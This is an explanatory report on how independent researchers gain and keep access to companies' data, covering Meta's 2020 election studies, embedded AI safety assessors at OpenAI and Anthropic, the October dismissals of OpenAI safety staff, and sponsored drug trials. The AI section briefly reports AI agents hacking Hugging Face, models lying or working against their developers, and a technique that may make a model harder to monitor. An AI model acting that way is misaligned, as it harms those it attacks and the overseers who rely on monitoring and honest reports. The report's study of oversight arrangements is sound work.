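The first four papers appeared in July 2023. In one experiment, some users saw posts in reverse chronological order instead of Facebook's algorithmic order. The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9 percent lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. In another, described by Princeton SPIA (2023), a random subset of 23,000 users saw no reshared posts for three months. They saw much less political news and ended up knowing less about the news. A third experiment showed people less content from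 sources that shared their politics. None of these changes had a detectable effect on political polarisation. The fourth paper found that conservatives and liberals on Facebook saw largely different political news.

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, presented the results as support for the company. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, Clegg (2023) wrote that they added to research showing "little evidence that key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization", meaning hostility towards the other side. The word "alone" makes this easy to defend, and Wagner told Hendrix that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause. Clegg also wrote that there was little evidence of "meaningful effects" on political attitudes and behaviour, a much bigger claim. The experiments lasted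 about three months, at the height of an election campaign, when views are probably hardest to change. Stroud said the papers "don't support all of those statements", according to Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn’t) shape our political views*.

Meta had wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers but held it back when Stroud and Tucker objected. The two had final say only over the papers, so they could not correct the statement. The academics didn't always oppose Meta over publicity. *Science* said that Meta and outside researchers had both asked it to add a question mark to "Wired to Split", its headline for the studies, and it declined.

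Later papers were more awkward for Meta. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (2024) drew on 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, some of whom deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the election. Using Facebook may have made people somewhat more likely to vote for Donald Trump. Matthew Gentzkow, one of the lead authors, says in SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* that this effect was not quite statistically significant, but that one of its size could decide a close election.

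People who left the platforms also felt slightly better. *US 2020 Election Study*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, summarises an April 2025 working paper that measured happiness, depression and anxiety. Leaving Facebook improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations and leaving Instagram by 0.041, compared with leaving for only one week. An improvement of 0.060 would move a typical person from the 50th to about the 52nd percentile. The effect is small, but the subject is sensitive for Meta, which school districts accuse of halting internal research into the same kind of harm.

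Other late results suited Meta. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effect of removing political adverts on knowledge, polarisation or turnout. Meta reviewed that paper and asked for no changes. In *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), an experiment cut people's exposure to such sources by about 70 percent, with no measurable effect on many outcomes.

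### The feed that changed during the experiment

The experiment with the chronological feed ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In early November, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ordinary feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group kept the ordinary feed, so Meta had altered the baseline for the academics' comparison, and the paper did not mention the changes.

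Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, examined a separate set of Facebook data. They found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24 percent during the period from 3 November to the following March. They argued that the temporary changes might explain much of the algorithm's apparent advantage, and that readers could wrongly credit Facebook's usual feed with protecting people from misinformation.

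A rough calculation suggests that the usual algorithm would still have shown less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the original paper reported. If the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy items, the algorithm's feed, with a share 40.9 percent lower, would have shown about 59. If the temporary changes cut the algorithm's figure by 24 percent for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, it would have shown about 68 without them, which is 32 percent fewer than the chronological feed rather than 41 percent. This assumes that the changes caused the whole drop and did not affect the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues also defined untrustworthy content differently from the original paper, and note that a surge of election misinformation may have hidden part of the changes' effect.

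The original authors answered that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and that their paper had warned another algorithm might give different results. They agreed that readers should not apply the finding to other periods but stood by their conclusions, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. *Science* did not correct the paper, but its editors published an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024), to make the caveat more prominent, as Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports.

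Meta said it had been open with the academics about the changes. Wagner told the journal's editor that Facebook had announced them publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. There is no evidence that Meta made the changes to improve the study's results, and the aftermath of the election gave it an obvious reason to make them. But Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company that knows it is being studied could change its algorithms to improve the results, because platforms don't have to register such changes.

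None of the promises in Facebook's 2020 announcement required it to give the academics a list of changes to the feed. The academics had full control over the text and could have described the changes in a paragraph, but only if they knew about them and recognised that they were important. The critics could test the result only because Meta had released another dataset, which it has not updated since 2022.

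A contract could require the company to keep a dated log of every change that might affect a study, and to confirm in writing before publication that the log is complete. Suppose outside academics compare pupils who use an AI homework tutor with pupils who don't, and the company makes the tutor less willing to give full answers halfway through the study. Without a log, the academics would report one average for two versions of the tutor, and parents might buy the worse version.

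### How far one partnership can be a guide

The study shows that a large company can let outsiders use its data and staff to publish findings it would rather not see. But there is no public record of Meta trying to block a paper, so the researchers aren't known to have needed their right to publish in a dispute. The unwelcome findings also did Meta fairly little harm, since one effect was tiny and the other fell short of statistical significance. The project therefore can't show whether Meta would have let researchers publish a result that threatened billions of dollars in sales.

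Wagner's presence improves the evidence but makes it harder to generalise. Meta's staff knew that he was watching and would publish his opinion, which may have made them more cooperative, so a company might treat unobserved academics worse. These academics could also do without Meta's money and hire their own public relations firm, which many researchers, especially in poorer countries, could not afford.

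The papers were also slow to appear. Facebook had expected the first ones in mid-2021 at the earliest, but they came out two years after that. Six of the 16 or 17 planned papers were out by May 2025, according to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, and others followed in March and July 2026. Without a deadline, a missing paper may just be late, which makes pre-registration less useful for detecting suppression. Embedded assessors at an AI company would need to publish much faster.

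Meta did not repeat the arrangement for the 2024 election. According to the advocacy group Free Press, a Meta spokesperson told WIRED that the company had no plans to allow similar research. Senator Edward Markey wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the decision in October 2024, calling the earlier studies "high-quality and informative." Meta had agreed to only one study, so it broke no promise by declining. As of early December 2026, no comparable partnership is known to have followed.

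Tucker, who co-led the academics, has since written about experiments that don't need a platform's consent. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes his commentary on a study in which other researchers reordered people's feeds and found an effect on hostility between parties. Such experiments can't give outsiders a company's internal records. Wagner suggests regulations that would help with this by protecting platforms' own researchers when they share data and speak openly about how the company works.

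## Outside safety assessors working inside AI companies

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic began admitting outsiders who, unlike the academics in Meta's 2020 partnership, look for dangers in AI models, including some the companies have not released. An AI company can't dismiss these embedded assessors for an unwelcome finding, but it can decide what they see and has some control over what they publish.

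### How outsiders got in

Outside testers often received a model only after training had ended, shortly before its release. Apollo Research tests whether AI models secretly work against their developers. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release is too late, because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company long before the public can use it. Much of the risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which a tester with only the finished model cannot examine.

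Some companies had already given outside assessors more access. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, was given access to participating companies' most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It also received private information about how the companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

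In the summer of 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI let two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the attack. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), their report revealed more about the scale of the attack and how badly the agents had behaved. But METR and Redwood called their investigation "brief", and many people in AI safety wanted assessors to have wider access.

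Anthropic then pledged to admit embedded evaluators with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge of "employee-like access". Employees can browse internal documents, follow their colleagues' discussions and ask another team about a rumour. An assessor who receives only a fixed set of records is limited in the same way as the academics at Meta, who could request only data they knew about.

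Ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published four areas it wanted assessors to test and seven principles for their work. One principle was that the company should have time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

### OpenAI's protocols

On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols on six subjects, from the scope of the work to publication. The assessors have also published some of the terms they agreed to, which help explain how the protocols will work.

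The protocols begin by defining a separate subject for each assessor, with access to suit it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that METR will set its own priorities within that run. Apollo will study whether models try to undermine human control and whether OpenAI would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some of its findings.

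Assessors can ask to see more during the assessment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI decides whether to grant these requests, but that Transluce will publicly report what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions. This reporting is one of the most useful terms in the agreement, because outsiders almost never learn what a company has declined to show its researchers.

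OpenAI will give Transluce's staff a secure environment on its premises, with devices, a temporary workspace and computing power. This makes it harder to steal a model, but working on the company's devices could reveal to managers which problem an assessor is pursuing. OpenAI must approve each embedded member of Transluce's staff, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A company could misuse that power to exclude its toughest critics, though no assessor is known to have complained of this.

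If Transluce disagrees with OpenAI about access or redactions, it first approaches its contact at the company. It can then appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Transluce can also go to the committee directly.

Transluce describes the committee as independent. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign website, points out that nine of the foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit company's board. One of the other two is Zico Kolter, who became the committee's chair in 2024, so the overlap may affect the committee less than the full board. But the committee belongs to OpenAI's parent organisation, so it is not an outside adjudicator, and Transluce mentions no further appeal.

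NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak with freely. If anyone else approaches Apollo, its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This would discourage an employee who wants to raise a problem without managers knowing.

Apollo also can't publish information from these discussions unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it in an attestation. This is reasonable because an engineer may be mistaken or know only some of the facts. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

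The conflict-of-interest rules cover disclosures and cooling-off periods, which normally make people wait before moving between an assessor and the company it assesses. Such conflicts are a real problem because the field is small. One of the safety researchers OpenAI dismissed was a founding member of Apollo. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. Transluce and its staff are taking no payment from OpenAI for the pilot.

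### What OpenAI can delay, redact or block

The last of the six subjects is publication, including periods of "responsible disclosure", in which a developer can fix a flaw before the public learns of it. OpenAI will receive Transluce's report before release, so it can delay publication somewhat. In its account of the agreement, Transluce doesn't say how many days OpenAI will have.

Delaying a report makes most sense for flaws that attackers could exploit. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities, such as a trick that defeats most of a model's safeguards, from behavioural flaws, such as a tendency to harm users' wellbeing. Transluce gives developers advance warning of security vulnerabilities, as is customary in computer security. If OpenAI had the same right to delay a report on a behavioural flaw, it could keep customers uninformed without protecting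 anyone from hackers.

OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, allow similar requests, even for the evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. Under those terms, OpenAI cannot request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Both assessors may disclose when redactions affect their conclusions.

The terms include only one outright ban, which prevents Transluce from publishing any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee instead.

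Under these published terms, OpenAI therefore has no general veto over assessors' conclusions, but its powers over evidence could have much the same effect in some cases. Transluce says OpenAI can "request" redactions, which suggests an assessor could refuse. But it also says disputes over redactions go to OpenAI's executives and the committee, and it doesn't claim a right to publish a disputed passage without their agreement.

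A hypothetical case shows how much information could be lost. An assessor finds 200 conversations in which a released model lied, but OpenAI's own test caught only 80 of them. An engineer says the team has known about this since the spring. The assessor then finds that a model used only inside the company lies more often than the released one.

Under terms like Apollo's, OpenAI couldn't object to the result just because it was embarrassing, but it could ask the assessor to remove the conversations as confidential, and perhaps even the fact that the test had missed 60 percent of the lies. The engineer's remark could appear only if OpenAI confirmed it or the assessor found other proof. Under Transluce's terms, the assessor could not publish the result for the internal model. Readers might learn that OpenAI's test was unreliable and that some evidence was missing, but not that the company had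 known for months or that a worse model was already in use.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic could redact any part of one METR review or stop its publication, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from Anthropic but did not alter its conclusions. The reviewers had begun work before Anthropic announced its new arrangements for evaluators, and they relied only on the company's internal risk report.

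METR had better terms for two reports it published on 5 November, and saw far more of Anthropic's private data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

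Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a way to make AI do much of its research, the details would be valuable to competitors, but readers also need them to judge how dangerous the development is. Better contract terms may not solve this problem. METR added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Other experts can't check METR's interpretation without seeing that evidence.

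In the other report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates research. This is good evidence that an assessor can publicly disagree with the company that let it in. It is not a hard test, because METR agreed with Anthropic on the more important question of whether the models were dangerous.

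| Agreement | What the company may do | What the assessor may disclose | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR, review of 20 October | Veto publication or redact any part | That Anthropic had these powers and made no redactions | Published without redactions |
| Anthropic and METR, reports of 5 November | Redact non-public information | That Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | Main conclusions published; in one report, most of the key evidence removed |
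| OpenAI and Transluce | Request redactions; no results on internal-only models | Refused requests for access, and whether restrictions affected conclusions | Work just beginning |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Request redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable; withhold attestation | The effect of redactions and of refused attestations | Work under way |

METR's terms improved between the two sets of reports, but the early review had a narrower scope and used less private data, so the company may have had less reason to redact it. METR's terms also may not apply to every assessor, since Anthropic reportedly has the right to sign off on the work of newcomers.

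### Whether the pilot meets Altman's pledge

Many safety researchers told NPR that OpenAI's pilot falls far short of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack discussions. Von Arx objected that employees help assessors find their blind spots. Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

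OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list and can seek official confirmation of things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

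Both sides can be right about the facts, because access can be deep in one area and absent elsewhere. But Altman promised something broader. Mowshowitz was pleased with OpenAI's choice of assessors and thought the pilot plausibly met the company's commitments under a separate agreement, the White House Accord. OpenAI's announcement didn't mention the September pledge, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was backing away from it. OpenAI could still keep the pledge. The company and Transluce have agreed that they intend to carry out a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

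Limits on access could also affect what assessors can conclude. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project for a team of six, with "scoped rules of access". On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that researchers at Nightingale thought these limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would be somewhat useful if Apollo explained which missing records made it inconclusive. But customers might hear only that outsiders had spent four months at OpenAI and found no proof of a problem.

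### Are the assessors neutral and accountable?

Even with full access, an assessor might not be neutral. OpenAI chose its four assessors and can decline to invite them back. The assessors also move in the same circles as the people they assess. Apollo has carried out joint research with OpenAI, and METR grew out of a research centre founded by Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026. Such ties don't prove bias, and people who understand frontier models well enough to test them have often worked with the companies that build them. Critics of the industry might still suspect an assessor of leniency, and executives might suspect it of exaggerating the dangers it was founded to study.

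Accountability is a separate problem. If a government inspector overlooks a fault, legislators can demand an explanation and courts can sometimes review the decision, but the public has no such power over METR or Apollo. Illinois will at least make yearly audits a legal duty from 2028, though they will cover less ground than some of these assessments.

Assessors have begun to make rules for themselves. Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum that also requires assessors to have a responsible disclosure policy. Such descriptions let readers see how an assessor worked, but a voluntary standard gives them little recourse if the assessor's judgement is poor.

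In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) values outside evaluators but thinks much of the talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI safety is premature. Financial auditors can check a company's accounts against settled rules, but AI companies don't usually make standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly prove false. There is also no agreed way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue about what it means and develop better standards.

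### The October dismissals

Embedded assessors depend on employees willing to explain what the records mean. About two and a half weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also taken part in it. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

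The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. That day, OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. A week later, the three published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, and each posted an account of events on X.

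Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety had called him into a meeting and said that the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni added that the investigation was unprecedented, that OpenAI was developing its policies during it, and that Korbak tried to follow the rules as they stood at each point.

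Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and had implied that he leaked intellectual property, which he denied. He had been seeking agreement among AI companies to keep their models monitorable, meaning that people can detect what a model is planning, for example by reading its written reasoning. The three said in the letter that board members and senior executives knew about this work, that Balesni had checked with his managers, and that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

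Wang, by contrast, said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. Messages to the executive appeared in her inbox without a clear label. When she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes and again asked IT to remove her access.

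All three denied being the source of a 1 September article in The Information about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. Balesni called the stated reasons for the dismissals a pretext. In the letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside assessors, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and reaffirm a culture in which staff can raise concerns. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations, but didn't ask for their jobs back.

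OpenAI defended firing the three researchers, saying "a thorough investigation" had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). In a memo to staff, a research leader strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

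OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of violations, but did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. NPR paraphrased the company as saying that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group. That wording suggests that contacts with the group may have been part of the case for dismissal. If so, OpenAI's statement is partly consistent with Korbak's account, and the dispute is about whether he had permission.

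### What remains unestablished

OpenAI has not said publicly what information each person mishandled, which rule they broke, or whether that rule was written down at the time. Outsiders also don't know whether it tolerated similar conduct by employees in other departments. The three have given a detailed defence, but they chose what to include, and no outsider has checked it against the company's records. OpenAI may have evidence it can't release without exposing private messages or trade secrets.

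The timing is only weak evidence, because employees who deal with outside safety groups handle more sensitive information than most and so have more chances to break the rules or annoy managers. Later events are also inconclusive. The three feared that OpenAI would end its work with METR or give assessors much narrower access. The first fear was mistaken, since OpenAI signed METR up again in November. Korbak thought the second had come true, and called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

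This case probably affects research indirectly. An engineer who has seen a colleague lose a job after talking to METR may answer an assessor's questions truthfully but volunteer nothing, especially if the engineer doesn't know exactly what the colleague did wrong. The case was not a dispute over a blocked paper, and it doesn't show that OpenAI suppressed a finding.

### The safeguard that was missing

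An independent adjudicator could have settled most of the factual questions without publishing any secrets. The adjudicator would have needed to see Korbak's messages to METR, the policy in force on the day he sent each one, and any approval from his managers. METR presumably still has its side of the written correspondence, so it would be hard for either party to leave something out. In Wang's case, the IT department's records should show whether and when she asked it to remove her access.

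The adjudicator could also have asked how OpenAI treated other employees who opened the wrong email or shared too much with an outside partner. Dismissing a safety researcher would look like retaliation if others normally got a warning for the same mistake, but OpenAI's case would be much stronger if it normally dismissed them too.

No such person is known to have had authority over the dispute. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* encourages employees to speak up and prohibits retaliation against those who do. But OpenAI says its own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of policy violations. An employee who accuses the company of retaliation would therefore be asking the decision-makers' colleagues to overturn the decision. The policy also protects reports to government agencies, but METR is not a government agency.

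The letter went to the Safety and Security Committee, among others. The committee could have asked for the records, but it isn't known to have the power to reinstate anyone, and it had issued no public ruling by early December. Transluce can take a dispute over redactions to the same committee, but an employee accused of telling an assessor too much has no known equivalent option.

California's AI law may cover some of the three because they worked on safety, but a conversation with an outside assessor would probably not count as a protected report. None of them is known to have brought a case under the law. A court could force OpenAI to produce its evidence, but a lawsuit might take years and end long after the assessors had finished their work.

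A simpler safeguard would have been a written rule from the start of the Hugging Face investigation, stating who could talk to METR, what they could share and who could approve exceptions. OpenAI's November protocols now cover discussions with employees. Employees on the approved list have some protection, since the company can't easily object to a conversation it has authorised. But others must ask first, which is a serious drawback if the most important warning comes from one of them. OpenAI could avoid this by letting anyone contact an assessor in confidence about a safety problem, while still requiring permission to hand over code or documents.

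### What a few weeks can reveal

Transluce's six weeks of work began in early December and should end in mid-January 2027. Apollo's four months of work will probably end around March. Until they publish, the public can't tell how OpenAI uses its right to request redactions, or whether the Safety and Security Committee ever sides with an assessor against the company's executives.

Early results may also look better than later ones. OpenAI knows that journalists and politicians are watching its first pilot, and the assessors know that it hasn't settled the terms of any larger project, so both have reasons to avoid a public quarrel. If Transluce publishes a damaging report in January and OpenAI still gives it broader access in the spring, that will be much stronger evidence of independence than a friendly first report. If OpenAI doesn't renew the arrangement, the reason may be hard to establish,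 since the company could cite costs or security.

The assessors' reports should at least list the requests that AI companies refuse. If Transluce asks for 40 sets of records and OpenAI refuses ten, readers will know both numbers and can see whether the refusals cluster around one subject. OpenAI publishes no similar list of its own staff's requests to release papers, though it may have refused some on the same subjects.

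## Medicine: who controls a sponsored study

For decades, drug companies have paid university researchers to test their products, while AI companies have let in outside assessors for only a few months. There is therefore much more evidence from medicine on what happens when a sponsor dislikes the results.

### Betty Dong's thyroid study

In 1987 Flint Laboratories asked Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), to compare its drug Synthroid with three competing versions of the same thyroid hormone. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year, partly because its maker claimed that other versions were not equivalent. Rennie (1997) recounts in *Thyroid Storm* that Dong's earlier work had favoured Synthroid and one other brand, and that both she and Flint expected Synthroid to prove better.

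Under the contract Dong signed in 1988, the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. The University of California prohibited such clauses. It allowed sponsors at most 30 days to comment on a paper, and 60 more if they wanted to file a patent. But it did not generally require central review of these contracts until 1993, and Dong assumed the clause was routine.

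By the end of 1990, the results showed that all four versions worked equally well. Patients had taken each one for at least six weeks, in random order. Dong's team calculated that switching patients to the cheaper versions could save $356 million a year.

Boots, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years attacking the study and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems. The medical journal *JAMA* sent the paper to five reviewers, accepted it and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before it was due to appear. One university lawyer had told her earlier that the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but another now warned that UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

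That July, company employees published their own analysis of Dong's data, without crediting her team, and reached the opposite conclusion. One of them was an associate editor of the journal that published it. By then Boots's drug business was part of Knoll, a subsidiary of the German chemical company BASF. BASF had paid $1.4 billion for the business and might have offered less if it had read Dong's paper.

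The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. On 7 November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law in promoting Synthroid, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's study. Eighteen days later Knoll's president met UCSF's chancellor and agreed not to block the paper. *JAMA* published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged, more than six years after the study ended. The *Los Angeles Times* (1997) reported that Knoll apologised for suppressing the findings but still called the study poorly designed.

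A newspaper and a regulator got the results released after the university's own rule had failed. Rennie, a *JAMA* editor, doubts that Boots would have sued if UCSF had stood behind its researchers. Nobody tested that prediction, and Rennie wasn't neutral, since the journal had lost a paper. UCSF could have asked a judge whether the clause was enforceable, but the researchers feared a long court battle and having to defend themselves afterwards.

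UCSF behaved differently in a dispute in 2000, when it had a better contract. Its researchers found that an experimental AIDS vaccine did not work, and refused to let the vaccine's maker, Immune Response, insert its own statistical analyses into their paper. The company withheld some of the data and brought a $7 million legal action against the university. The researchers published anyway, without the withheld data, and the case ended after the university filed a counterclaim arguing that the contract allowed them to publish.

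### Nancy Olivieri and Apotex

Nancy Olivieri treated patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children. Regular transfusions keep these patients alive but overload their bodies with iron, and the standard drug for removing it is unpleasant to take. Olivieri hoped a pill called deferiprone could replace that drug, and the pharmaceutical company Apotex sponsored two trials of the pill.

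*The Olivieri Report*, the result of an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers, found that the contracts differed on confidentiality. The April 1993 contract, for a trial comparing the two drugs, let Apotex control communication of the data until a year after the trial ended, which complied with University of Toronto policy. The October 1995 contract, for a longer study of deferiprone alone, had no confidentiality clause. Both let Apotex stop the trial at any time.

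In early 1996 Olivieri concluded from the longer study that the drug was losing its effect. The chair of the hospital's research ethics board directed her to inform patients. Apotex disputed the risk, ended both trials on 24 May and warned her of legal consequences if she told anyone about the risk.

The finding came from the study whose contract had no confidentiality clause, so the lack of a ban on publication isn't enough to protect a researcher. As with OpenAI's exit agreements, a legal threat can deter people even if it might fail in court. An explicit right to publish would make such a threat less convincing.

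Olivieri ignored the warnings and reported her results at a scientific meeting. In February 1997 she identified a second risk, that the drug might worsen liver scarring, and informed her patients and the regulators. The *New England Journal of Medicine* published her findings in August 1998. The Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors, gave her legal support for the first two years of the dispute. Even so, CAUT's inquiry found that Apotex's warnings had at times substantially impeded her academic freedom.

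The University of Toronto acknowledged its responsibility to defend that freedom, but until early 1999 it made only ineffective requests to Apotex. Meanwhile it was discussing a donation from Apotex towards a $92 million research centre, which would have been the largest gift in the university's history. This was a serious conflict of interest, though it doesn't prove that the university held back because of the money.

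Accounts of Olivieri's conduct differ. A review commissioned by the hospital concluded in 1998 that she had failed to report the second risk to the ethics board. CAUT's inquiry rejected this, because the trials had already ended and she no longer had that duty. CAUT had supported Olivieri during the dispute, but its inquiry could cite extensive documents. Apotex had some basis for its confidence in deferiprone, which European regulators approved in 1999 and the FDA approved in 2011, both for limited groups of patients. But patients in a trial cannot give informed consent unless they are told about plausible risks, even if scientists disagree about them.

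As in Dong's case, a favourable analysis of the disputed data was published. Gideon Koren, Olivieri's former collaborator, reported that the drug was safe and effective. He did not disclose that Apotex was funding his research or mention the risks Olivieri had identified.

### The journal editors' rule

In September 2001 the editors of leading medical journals, including *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced a common policy, *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability*, through the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). They would not review or publish any study whose sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. Authors would have to disclose the sponsor's role, and many of the journals would ask the responsible author to sign a statement confirming access to the data and control of the decision to publish. A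 sponsor could still review a paper for a limited time, such as 30 to 60 days, to protect its patents.

The wording has changed since then. According to ICMJE's *Recommendations for the Conduct, Reporting, Editing, and Publication of Scholarly Work* (2025), authors "should avoid" agreements that interfere with their access to all of a study's data or their freedom to analyse and publish it independently. Journals may ask to see the agreements in confidence. ICMJE (2026) revised this guidance in January 2026, and an annotated ICMJE copy marks a change to "must", apparently replacing the "should" in "should avoid".

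The editors also added a section on data. When academics and company employees write a paper together, at least one academic author should have accessed the primary data and be able to take part in the analysis. ICMJE's *Clinical Trials* states that research agreements should expressly provide for authors' access to the data, and it makes public registration of a trial a condition of publication.

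Journals' threat to reject studies works because a company signs the contract before it knows the results. Suppose a drug company thinks a trial has a 60 percent chance of success. A published success would be worth $50 million in extra sales, and a published failure would cost $30 million. If journals reject every study whose sponsor has a veto, a company that keeps its veto gains nothing from publication. If it gives up the veto, it gains $18 million on average (60 percent of $50 million, minus 40 percent of $30 million), so it should let the researchers publish.

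If the chance of success is only 20 percent, giving up the veto would cost the company an average of $14 million, so it would be better off keeping the veto and staying out of the journals. The rule therefore works best for studies that the sponsor expects to like. Flint had expected to like Dong's study, so such a rule might have persuaded it to drop the clause in 1988, but once the results were in, Boots wanted journals to refuse the study.

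The rule also depends on editors finding out about vetoes. In the first example, a company that secretly kept its veto could publish a success and withhold a failure, for an average gain of $30 million, which is $12 million more than it would gain by following the rule. ICMJE encourages other journals to follow its recommendations but cannot require them to, so a company can also try a less demanding journal.

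Companies can also choose more compliant researchers. In 2000, commercial firms that run trials received 60 percent of the drug industry's research grants in the United States, and academics received 40 percent. The editors thought many academics accepted harsh terms because they knew the sponsor would otherwise hire someone else.

### What medical schools agreed to

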